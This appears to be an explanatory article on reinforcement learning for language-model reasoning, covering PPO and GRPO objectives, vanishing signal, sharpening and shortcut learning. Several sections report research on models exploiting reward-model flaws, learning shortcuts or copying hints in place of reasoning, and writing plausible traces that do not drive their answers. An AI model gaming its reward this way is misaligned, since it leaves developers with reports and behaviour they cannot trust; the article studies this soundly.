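# Rewarding the quality of reasoning in reinforcement learning for language models, and the overfitting this is meant to prevent

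## How does reinforcement learning reward a model's reasoning?

In reinforcement learning, a program produces outputs, a rule scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it to improve performance on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. In the simplest form of this training, the score depends only on the final answer, even though the model may write thousands of words of reasoning first.

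An answer-only reward of this kind takes little compute, and it has produced strong models. But training can stall once the model solves its easy problems, or the model can learn shortcuts that skip the reasoning. Some researchers therefore add a trace term to the reward, a penalty or bonus that depends on the length, form or quality of the working. Its effect depends on how the training algorithm uses scores to change the model, and on which words of the response get the credit.

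### From a prompt to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In a process called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. Because each token is drawn at random, one prompt produces different responses on different tries. Reinforcement learning needs that variety because it works by making some of the tries more likely than others. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling in the field's standard terms, in which the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model, which sets the probabilities, is the policy.

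A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Suppose three pens cost 2 euros and the problem is to find the price of twelve. In a sound trace, the model works out that twelve pens make four groups of three, then multiplies four by two to get 8. An answer checker, which is an ordinary program, compares the 8 with the stored solution and returns a reward of 1. If the model instead subtracts four from twelve without a good reason, it also gets 8 and receives the same reward.

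In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) credits the approach to Lambert and colleagues. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) describe a three-stage training loop in which the current model generates responses to a batch of prompts, the system assesses them, and the algorithm updates the model before the next batch. For programming problems, the checker goes beyond comparing numbers and runs the model's code against test cases.

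The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). For reasoning tasks, the researchers used fixed rules to compute rewards instead of reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict a score. They had seen models exploit flaws in these networks during large-scale training. Over the training run, their model R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. Its responses also grew much longer, although no part of the reward was based on length.

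### The PPO objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, and language-model developers took it over later. It solves a practical problem. Sampling is expensive, so one would like to make several updates from each batch of samples, but with simpler methods this often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. PPO maximizes an objective that removes the incentive for large changes:

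$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}\left(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the sampled tokens. The advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, is an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected after $y_t$.

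The probability ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of a token under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the frozen copy that generated the responses. If the token's probability was 0.30 under the frozen copy and is 0.36 under the updated model, the ratio is 1.2. The update pushes the ratio up when the advantage is positive and down when it is negative.

The clip limits the push. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the value that Schulman and colleagues suggest, a token with a positive advantage stops adding to the objective once its ratio passes 1.2, so the algorithm gains nothing by raising that 0.30 beyond 0.36 in this round. For a token with a negative advantage the gain stops at 0.8, or a probability of 0.24. The minimum in the formula covers updates that have gone the wrong way. Say a token has a negative advantage and its ratio has nevertheless risen to 1.5. The unclipped product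 is then the smaller of the two, so it stays in force and pulls the probability back down. (The popular walk-through by Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, takes the larger product when the advantage is negative. That is not the original formula, and it would switch off exactly this correction.)

The clip matters more in some settings than in others. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon$ at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. Language-model training can use a much looser clip. In one stage of training R1, DeepSeek-AI used an objective with the same clip but set $\epsilon$ to 10, because a low value cut off the learning signal for many tokens. At that setting, the limit takes effect only once a token has become eleven times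 as likely.

### The advantage and the value model

Kumar and colleagues define the advantage as $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the total future reward expected from the text so far and $Q(s,a)$ is the total expected after adding a particular next token. These expectations are unknown, so PPO trains a second network, called the value model or critic, to estimate $V$ for every partial response.

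Suppose that halfway through the pen problem the value model puts the expected reward at 0.6, and that after the words "four groups" the estimate rises to 0.9. Those words then carry a gain of 0.3, before the checker has even run. PPO collects such changes from the current token to the end of the response by a recipe called generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t=\delta_t+\gamma\kappa\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\kappa)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots,\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

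In this formula, $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (language-model work often leaves it at 1). The decay $\kappa$, which most papers write as $\lambda$, sets how much a later surprise affects the advantage of earlier tokens. When $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ both equal 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the advantage is the total reward from token $t$ onward minus $V_t$. When $\kappa$ is 0.95, a surprise at the final token counts at about 0.6% of its strength for a token a hundred places earlier. The rest of that earlier token's advantage depends on the value model's estimates.

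Those guesses are hard to get right in long reasoning. DeepSeek-AI point out that a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at first, so a partial trace predicts the final reward poorly. They compared PPO with GRPO, the algorithm described below, on a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH. PPO did considerably worse with $\kappa$ at the common default of 0.95, but nearly matched GRPO when $\kappa$ was 1. This is one comparison on one model, but it is reason enough to distrust a weak PPO baseline if a paper on long reasoning doesn't report $\kappa$.

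### The full reward, and where each part lands

A typical reward for a whole response, once a designer has added a trace term, looks like this:

$$R(x,y)=r_{\text{answer}}(x,y)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}+\lambda\,r_{\text{trace}}(x,y)$$

The answer reward is the checker's 1 or 0. The middle part is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the output probabilities of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the sum of logarithms estimates it from a single response. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the current model gives it 0.60, the logarithm of their ratio is 0.69, and with $\beta$ at 0.04 the penalty for that token is about 0.03. *Fine-Tuning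 Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) combined this penalty with PPO to keep a language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The clip measures how much the model has changed since the last batch, so many small updates can each stay within its limit and still add up to a large change. The KL penalty measures that accumulated change from a reference model. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, so its penalty measured change only since the last replacement.

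The last part is the trace term, weighted by $\lambda$. It can be a form term, which measures surface features such as length, layout or language, or a quality term, which is meant to measure whether the reasoning is sound. There are other ways to combine a trace term with the answer reward, but adding them is more common than the label "answer-only" suggests. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward based solely on the correctness of final predictions, yet the reward for R1-Zero also included a form term for enclosing the reasoning in the right tags, with the same weight as the accuracy reward.

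PPO works token by token, so a designer has to decide at which token each part of the reward arrives. In the usual arrangement, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score arrives at the end of the response and the KL penalty at every token. Reward terms for the reasoning trace arrive at the token where their measurement is complete.

| Part of the reward | In PPO | In GRPO |
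|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | Last token of the response | One score per response, which sets the advantage of all its tokens |
| KL penalty | Every token, inside the reward | Every token, but in the training objective and outside the reward |
| Trace term for the whole trace (length, format, language) | Usually the last token | Part of the response's single score |
| Trace term for each step | Last token of each step | End of each step, which counts toward the tokens up to that point |

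PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, so the total penalty tends to grow with the length of the trace. For a trace of 2,000 tokens with an average log ratio of 0.1 per token and a $\beta$ of 0.001, the penalty totals 0.2, a fifth of the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek-AI suggest that this may act as a hidden penalty on length and keep responses from growing, but they do not isolate the effect in an experiment. PPO may therefore put some pressure on the trace even when the reward has no term for it.

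### GRPO and its group baseline

The value model in PPO is typically about as large as the model in training, which makes it costly in memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, to get rid of it. GRPO keeps the probability ratio and the clip. For its baseline it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

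$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right seven times. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.125 / 0.331, or about 0.38. The wrong one gets −0.875 / 0.331, or about −2.65. So the lone failure pushes seven times as hard as any single success, and the eight advantages sum to zero. With one correct response out of eight the numbers change places: the success gets 2.65 and each failure −0.38. When all eight are correct there are no differences left to learn from, which is one way for answer-only training to stall.

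Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any bonus that all eight responses earn equally. The division also removes scale, so doubling every reward in the group changes nothing. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), working with image-and-text models in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, wanted errors to count for more on questions where people find mistakes hard to spot. Their main method leaves out the division because it would have cancelled that extra weight.

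GRPO with an answer-only reward gives every step in a response the same advantage, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes. If the wrong response in the example contains nine sound steps and one mistake, all ten get −2.65. If one of the seven correct responses reached 8 by the pointless subtraction, that subtraction gets 0.38, like every other step in the response. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO with step rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step and all later ones.

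*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because it calculates a response's advantage only by comparison with other responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. GRPO has still spread widely, which suggests that not needing a value model makes up for the extra samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the dominant choice for training reasoning models. Besta and colleagues agree that recent reasoning systems often use this type of training, but they consider PPO still relevant because its value model assigns credit to individual tokens more accurately.

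There is less evidence about trace terms, the parts of a reward that depend on the reasoning trace, in PPO itself than the size of the literature suggests, so each result should be reported with the name of its algorithm. Some findings probably carry over between algorithms. When Pang and colleagues used their modified reward with both algorithms on the same model, accuracy on the hard-to-check questions rose from 51.9% to 56.0% with PPO and from 51.6% to 56.8% with GRPO. But their reward depended only on the question and the correctness of the answer, not on the trace. A trace term that singles out particular steps depends much more on how the algorithm assigns credit, which is where PPO and GRPO differ most.

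### Answers or steps: the early comparisons

The choice between rewarding answers and rewarding steps is older than RLVR. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two on grade-school word problems and found similar rates of wrong final answers but a larger difference in reasoning. Among correctly answered problems, a model that saw only five human-written solutions and then trained directly on whether its final answers were correct made a mistake in its trace 12.4% of the time. The figure was 3.8% for a model that learned from human-written solutions and human labels on single steps. Using a reward model trained only on final-answer labels to choose the training samples lowered the 12.4% to 5.5%, which closed much of the gap without any step labels. The human raters disagreed enough that the ranges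 around those figures overlap. The researchers used expert iteration rather than PPO for reinforcement learning. Expert iteration repeatedly selects a model's best samples and trains the model to imitate them.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on single steps and trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a trace. The solutions it picked from many samples were correct for 78.2% of a set of MATH problems, clearly more than those picked by a model trained on final answers. The researchers deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model is trained against such a score. Human labels on this scale are expensive, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) recounts how later researchers turned to labels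 that software generates automatically and to step checkers trained with formal verification tools.

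## Why can rewarding only the answer make learning stop early?

When answer-only training stalls or the model does badly on new problems, people tend to say the model has overfitted or converged too early. They use these terms for three problems with different causes.

The learning signal can vanish because the model always solves its training prompts or never does. The model can also sharpen, concentrating its probability on the answers it already gives most often. Or it can learn a shortcut that earns more reward than reasoning does on the training tasks. Shortcut learning is the closest of the three to overfitting in the statistical sense, where a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. The reward curve can be flat in all three cases, so it isn't enough to identify the problem.

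### Vanishing signal

If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a reward of 1 or 0 has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95, and zero when the model never fails.

The variance matters because the update depends on differences in reward between responses. The simplest baseline subtracts $p$ from every reward. Correct responses make up a fraction $p$ of the samples and each gets an advantage of $1-p$, so the total upward push is $p(1-p)$, and the total downward push on wrong responses is the same size. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which leaves a total of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This total falls more slowly as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, but at $p=0.99$ it is only a fifth of its value at $p=0.5$. *DisCO* (2025) traces GRPO's neglect of very easy and very hard questions to this feature of its advantage formula.

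With small groups the loss is more abrupt. A group of $G$ responses gives no signal at all if every response is correct or every response is wrong, and the probability of that is

$$P(\text{no signal})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, the probability that a group is useless is less than 1% at $p=0.5$, 43% at $p=0.9$ and 92% at $p=0.99$. It exceeds one half when $p$ is above about 0.917 or below about 0.083. Larger groups are useless less often. At $p=0.95$, the probability is 66% for a group of eight, 44% for a group of 16 (the size in *DeepSeek-R1*) and 4% for a group of 64 (the size in *DeepSeekMath*).

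This happens often in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a standard GRPO run on MATH, with groups of eight, in which 58.77% of 16,882 training steps produced no difference in reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, recommends logging this share from the first step, because other measurements can look healthy after learning has stopped.

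A count of unanimous groups includes both all-correct and all-wrong ones, so these figures don't show that the model has run out of hard problems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) separates prompts by difficulty. Easy prompts contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per run, prompts of learnable difficulty to 3.13, and the hard prompts that the model failed to learn to 2.14. In those runs, then, hard prompts lost more signal than easy ones. Lost signal didn't fully explain their slow progress, however, because about 22% of the hard prompts got at least as many useful updates as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly.

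Learning can stall on hard problems because of training done before reinforcement learning. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studies models after too much supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. When the success rate is very low, nearly every group of answers is all wrong. At the worst point of training, 85% of groups provided no gradient, so the model effectively stopped learning.

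A prompt with no advantage can still affect the model through the KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 MATH problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The KL penalty dominated the update, so such prompts mostly hold the model close to its reference version.

PPO doesn't use groups, but its learning signal also fades as its value estimates improve. Once the value model has learned that the policy always answers a prompt correctly, it predicts a reward of about 1, so a correct response has an advantage of about zero. Most of the remaining signal comes from errors in the value estimates.

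In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO can stall on solved problems well before the model has learned all it can from them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the MATH training set. Ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy from 82.5% to 86.4% on the MATH test problems, and from 21.5% to 26.6% on the harder AIME 2025. When they drew half of each group by a different sampling method, which chooses evenly among the most likely next tokens, accuracy reached 90.8% on MATH and 41.7% on AIME with the same model, data and answer reward.

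In Liang and colleagues' derivation, the unusual sampling brings back differences in reward by making some responses fail on easy prompts and some succeed on hard ones. This is a better explanation than the contrast between differently structured correct responses, which they partly credit. That contrast can't be the explanation when the reward is 1 or 0, because an all-correct group has zero advantage however varied its responses are.

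### Sharpening

A model can also become narrower as it keeps learning. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, studied this by sorting a model's errors into four layers according to what would remove them. The total error is 1 − pass@1, where pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled response is correct. One possible fix is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how often sampling picks unlikely tokens. Another is to sample many responses and take a majority vote.

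| Layer of error | After GRPO |
|---|---|
| Lowering the temperature removes it | Smaller |
| A majority vote removes it | Smaller |
| The correct answer turns up, but a wrong one is more common | Larger |
| The correct answer never turns up | Unchanged |

So GRPO mostly removed errors that a user could have removed by sampling less randomly or by taking a majority vote over several answers. When the model's most common answer to a prompt was wrong, training made that answer even more common and the correct one rarer.

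Fan blames the objective itself. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the model ends with answer $a$, and $a^*$ the correct answer. Pass@1 is then $q(a^*)$, and it splits exactly into two halves:

$$\text{pass@1}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Brier}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The Brier score measures how well a set of probabilities forecasts an outcome. The identity holds for the form $2q(a^*)-\sum_a q(a)^2$, where higher scores are better. The remaining term, $\sum_a q(a)^2$, measures how concentrated the model's answers are, whether or not they are correct. It is 1 when the model always gives the same answer and small when the answers are scattered.

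The answer to the twelve pens problem is 8. Suppose the model answers 8 with probability 0.3, 24 with probability 0.5 and 6 with probability 0.2. The concentration is 0.38 and the Brier score is 0.22, which average to a pass@1 of 0.3. If the model then stops giving 6 as an answer and answers 24 with probability 0.7, concentration rises to 0.58 and the Brier score drops to 0.02. Pass@1 is still 0.3, so the model has become more confident in a wrong answer without losing any reward.

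That explains why the reward doesn't counteract sharpening, but not what causes it. If a model could adjust its answers to each prompt separately, the exact gradient of pass@1 would raise the probability of the correct answer and lower that of the most common wrong answer the most. The damage in Fan's third layer must therefore have another cause, probably that the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. On most training prompts the model's most common answer is right, so training reinforces a general tendency to favor that answer, and the tendency carries over to prompts where the most common answer is wrong.

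Variety among correct responses can shrink without any such spillover. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) formally proves that reinforcement learning reduces variety through a bias in what it selects and reinforces. For example, suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 60% of its attempts and by method B in 20%, and fails in the other 20%. Both methods earn the same advantage, but A comes up, and is reinforced, three times as often. If the model has one adjustable score for each of the three outcomes, an average update makes A more likely and failure less likely, but it also makes B slightly less likely, although every response that used B was correct.

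Researchers disagree about how harmful this narrowing is. A common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. *AGPO* (2026) reports that PPO, GRPO and a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE all tend to raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for larger $k$. *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) reports that with many samples, trained models miss correct answers that the original model could reach. The trained models' individual tokens sometimes become less predictable even as their final answers become less varied.

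But whether this loss appears depends on the number of samples. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, ordinary GRPO raised pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 48.0% to 57.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 27.8% to 44.5% for a smaller one. A loss that appears only after hundreds of attempts may not matter to someone who asks once. It matters more for further training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model still produces.

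Sharpening can give GRPO a signal on tasks the model rarely solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) considers a task with five steps in a row. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.3, it solves the whole task 0.24% of the time. At 0.7 per step, it solves the task 17% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts rises from about 2% to 77%. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) treats moderate sharpening as beneficial and criticizes only excessive sharpening.

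Training on one kind of task can weaken the learning signal for a later one. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models on mathematics and on following precise instructions, in both orders. Mathematics training raised the average success rate on instructions but reduced the number of prompts with any successful response. Instruction training made the models start their mathematics responses with a direct answer more often, instead of working step by step, and left less variation in reward for later mathematics training.

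### When a shortcut pays better

A shortcut can beat reasoning even if the signal is strong and the model still samples both. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a model can use either of two strategies on a set of easy and hard tasks.

| Strategy | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | 95% easy | Half easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.9075 | 0.525 |
| Reasoning | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.885 | 0.75 |

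The shortcut is slightly better on easy tasks (reasoning leaves more room for slips) and nearly useless on hard ones. When 95% of the training tasks are easy, its average reward is $0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.10=0.9075$, against 0.885 for reasoning, so training favours the shortcut. On an even mix it scores 0.525 and reasoning scores 0.75. If $e$ is the share of easy tasks, the shortcut wins when

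$$0.05\,e>0.50\,(1-e),\qquad\text{that is, when } e>\tfrac{0.50}{0.55}\approx 0.91$$

The shortcut gains a little on each easy task and loses a lot on each hard one, so training favors it only when there are more than ten easy tasks for every hard one. GRPO lowers this threshold slightly, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences on prompts where almost every response is correct. If the model uses each strategy half the time and GRPO draws groups of eight, training favors the shortcut when more than about 89% of tasks are easy.

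The example depends on the model using one strategy for every task. A model that could distinguish easy tasks from hard ones would take the shortcut on the easy ones and reason on the hard ones. It would score 0.9325 on the mostly easy mix, more than either strategy alone, so answer-only training would reward switching too. Whether a model learns to switch depends on how well it can predict a task's difficulty from the prompt, and on whether training includes enough hard tasks to make switching worthwhile.

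Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures. Here the trait is using the shortcut, and the pressure comes from the shortcut's higher average reward. A trait can spread without being explicitly rewarded, as long as responses with it score better than responses without it.

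Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make the same idea exact with the Price equation, which George Price devised in 1970 to describe natural selection. For a trait that one can read off the response itself, the change in its frequency $T$ over one update is

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,u)$$

Here $u$ is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and $\omega$ is the factor by which the update multiplied that response's probability. Suppose half of the responses use the shortcut, and an update makes each of these 4% more likely and each of the others 4% less likely. The covariance is 0.02, so the shortcut's share grows from 50% to 52%. The equation only accounts for the change each update makes. Soubki and colleagues point out that it can't forecast a whole training run, because the factors change with every update.

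They also ran an experiment that resembles the two-strategy example. They gave a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint from another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 updates, the models trained with hints that were right at least 50% of the time followed almost every hint in a test where all the hints were wrong. Changing the hint had almost no effect on the models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or on a model trained without hints.

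With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information, so copying it earned no more reward than guessing. When the hint was right at least 50% of the time, copying evidently earned more than such a small model could get by doing the arithmetic. The prompt asked for a single letter, so a model that didn't copy had to work out the answer silently, and the experiment can't show a shortcut replacing written reasoning. But it does show that the share of correct hints in training affected which strategy spread, even though the reward never favoured copying as such.

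### The shortcut theorem

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prove a more general result. They divide each input into a reasoning feature $C$, a shortcut feature $S$, and noise. $C$ is the logical structure needed to derive the answer, while $S$ is correlated with the right answer only in the training data. For arithmetic problems, $C$ would be the operations to carry out, and $S$ might be a particular word or the length of the question. The reward $R$ is either 1 or 0.

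The theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the shortcut fully explains the training reward, so that anyone who knows $S$ can't predict $R$ any better by also knowing $C$. In symbols, $R\perp C\mid S$. The other is that $S$ is much easier to learn than $C$, where ease means the number of examples that training needs from a random start. Under these assumptions, answer-only training "admits" a solution in which the model's internal representation $Z$ depends on the shortcut alone:

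$$Z\approx h(S),\qquad I(Z;C\mid S)=0$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one quantity from another. The equation means that the representation contains no information about the reasoning feature beyond what the shortcut already provides.

The proof starts from the fact that $S$ is enough to predict the reward, so a representation built from $S$ alone can earn close to the maximum. A representation that also includes $C$ earns no more and is harder to learn, so training should produce the one without it. That representation is a function of $S$, so it can't contain any information about $C$ that $S$ lacks.

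The first and last steps are sound, but they establish only that a shortcut solution exists. The middle step is supposed to show that training finds it, and depends almost entirely on the assumption about ease of learning. Chen and colleagues define ease from a random start, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a trained language model, which may already reason fairly well and may never have tried the shortcut. Training can't reinforce a response that the model doesn't sample. Chen and colleagues concede that their result weakens when the shortcut is hard to learn or the reasoning is simple.

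The assumption about the reward is also strong. It fails in the two-strategy example, where reasoning still affects the reward because it raises the score on hard tasks from 0.10 to 0.60. The theorem covers a shortcut that earns as much reward as reasoning and is easier to learn. In the example, the shortcut earns more, so training favors it even if both strategies are equally familiar to the model. A few hard tasks in the training set are enough to violate the assumption, but it may take many for training to favor reasoning instead.

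A companion theorem covers adding more data. Let $\eta$ be the share of problem types on which the shortcut works, and $\delta$ the smallest average loss on the rest. If the model has already learned the shortcut, its error on new data is at least $(1-\eta)\,\delta$, however large the training set. Likewise, in the example, training on ten times as many tasks would leave both averages unchanged if 95% of them were still easy.

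To test the theory, Chen and colleagues rewrote 472 MATH problems so that the prompt changed a rule of arithmetic, such as doing addition before multiplication. Qwen2.5-7B trained with answer rewards scored 79.2% on the original problems and 43.6% on the altered ones. When trained with rewards for each step, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. Two other models showed the same pattern. The answer-trained models often restated the new rule and then calculated with the old one.

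This is good evidence that step rewards helped on these problems, but weaker evidence for the theorem. The results don't include the models before reinforcement learning. The habit of multiplying first surely comes from pretraining, so answer rewards may have failed to remove it.

Under some conditions, answer-only training does find the right steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses tasks in which the model must choose a suitable operation at each step. If every wrong choice makes a correct final answer much less likely, right choices receive noticeably more reward, and training time grows only with the square of the number of steps. The opposite case is parity, the task of saying whether a count is odd or even. Any wrong sequence of steps still passes the checker half the time, so the reward gives almost no information about which step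 to fix.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend the optimistic view stated in their title, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. This view is compatible with the shortcut examples if we read it as a claim about tasks where sound reasoning is the most reliable way to the answer. The model matters as well as the task. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model skipped explicit reasoning in 96% of sampled cases after training, while a 7-billion-parameter model worked step by step in 97.5%.

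### Which failures could a trace term address?

A reward term that scores the reasoning trace can restore the training signal on prompts the model already solves. If eight responses are all correct but their traces score differently, the rewards differ again, and GRPO magnifies even a tiny difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of the eight earn a bonus of 0.01, the mean reward is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as if four responses had been right and four wrong. On such prompts the trace term determines the whole direction of the update, and reducing its weight hardly changes this. A term that measures reasoning quality well would keep the model improving its reasoning, while one that measures form would keep it adjusting length or layout, and the signal in the log would look healthy in both cases.

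When every response to a prompt fails, a quality reward that is given only for correct answers is zero for all of them and can't help. An ungated quality reward could help, because it can distinguish a sound attempt with a slip at the end from a hopeless one. In *TAPO*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues object that answer-only rewards treat these two alike. If the aim is only to avoid wasting computation on groups of responses that all succeed or all fail, it is simpler to filter out the prompts that produce them.

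Adding a reward for the reasoning trace is a poor remedy for sharpening. It may preserve a correct minority answer if the reasoning behind it scores better than the reasoning behind the popular wrong one, but the model will still concentrate on whatever kind of trace the combined reward favours. Fan's remedy instead acts on the distribution of final answers.

Adding a reward for reasoning is a natural way to discourage shortcuts. It can make reasoning bring more reward than a shortcut without changing the mix of tasks, provided that the score can distinguish reasoning from its imitation. Chen and colleagues argue that step rewards rule out shortcuts altogether, but they assume that a model relying on a shortcut can't write intermediate steps that pass the check. Language models are good at writing plausible steps towards an answer they reached some other way.

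## Do models trained only on answers stop using their reasoning?

A model can write out sensible reasoning but not use it to reach its answer. In experiments with small models, answer-only training often leaves this problem in place and sometimes makes it worse. On other tasks, the same training makes models rely more on their written reasoning. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the model can get the reward without using that reasoning.

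The most direct evidence comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. Before and after training, they measured how much the model's answers depended on its reasoning traces and whether another model could follow those traces.

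### Causal importance and sufficiency

To measure causal importance, Yu and colleagues cut the trace short. They keep only its first $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record $p_k$, the probability of the answer it originally gave. If the whole trace has $T$ tokens, $p_T$ is the probability of that answer after all of them. The score, called CIR, averages the difference over every possible cut:

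$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k\,\|\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average. Here each distribution has just two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. With $m$ as the average of $p_k$ and $p_T$,

$$\text{JS}(p_k\,\|\,p_T)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_k\,\|\,m)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_T\,\|\,m)$$

With base-2 logarithms the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones.

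The answer to the problem of the twelve pens is 8. Suppose the model would answer 8 with probability 0.95 after one token of reasoning and 0.99 at the end. If the probability hardly moves in between, CIR is at most about 0.01, and the trace made almost no difference. Now suppose the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and jumps to 0.99 when the model writes "four groups". The divergence is 0.72 for every cut in the first half and zero afterwards, so CIR is 0.36.

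The score depends on when the model uses its reasoning, as well as whether it does. If the same jump came a tenth of the way through, and the model spent the rest of the trace checking its work, CIR would be only 0.07. A low score therefore shows that the model settled on its answer early, but not necessarily before any reasoning.

The other measurement, sufficiency, concerns the reader. Yu and colleagues delete any exact copy of the answer $y$ from the trace $t$, which leaves a cleaned trace $t'$. They then ask a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer twice, once with the question $q$ and once without it:

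$$\text{SR}=\mathbf{1}\left[\,v(t')=v(t',q)\,\right]$$

Here $v$ is the verifier's answer, and the score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. A trace that mentions four groups of pens at 2 euros a group would pass, because the verifier can multiply without seeing the question. A trace that contains only a plan to work out the price from the information given would fail. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test is lenient, since a trace can pass with steps missing. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. The choice of verifier made little difference, as scores from GPT-4.1-mini correlated with the original scores at 0.97.

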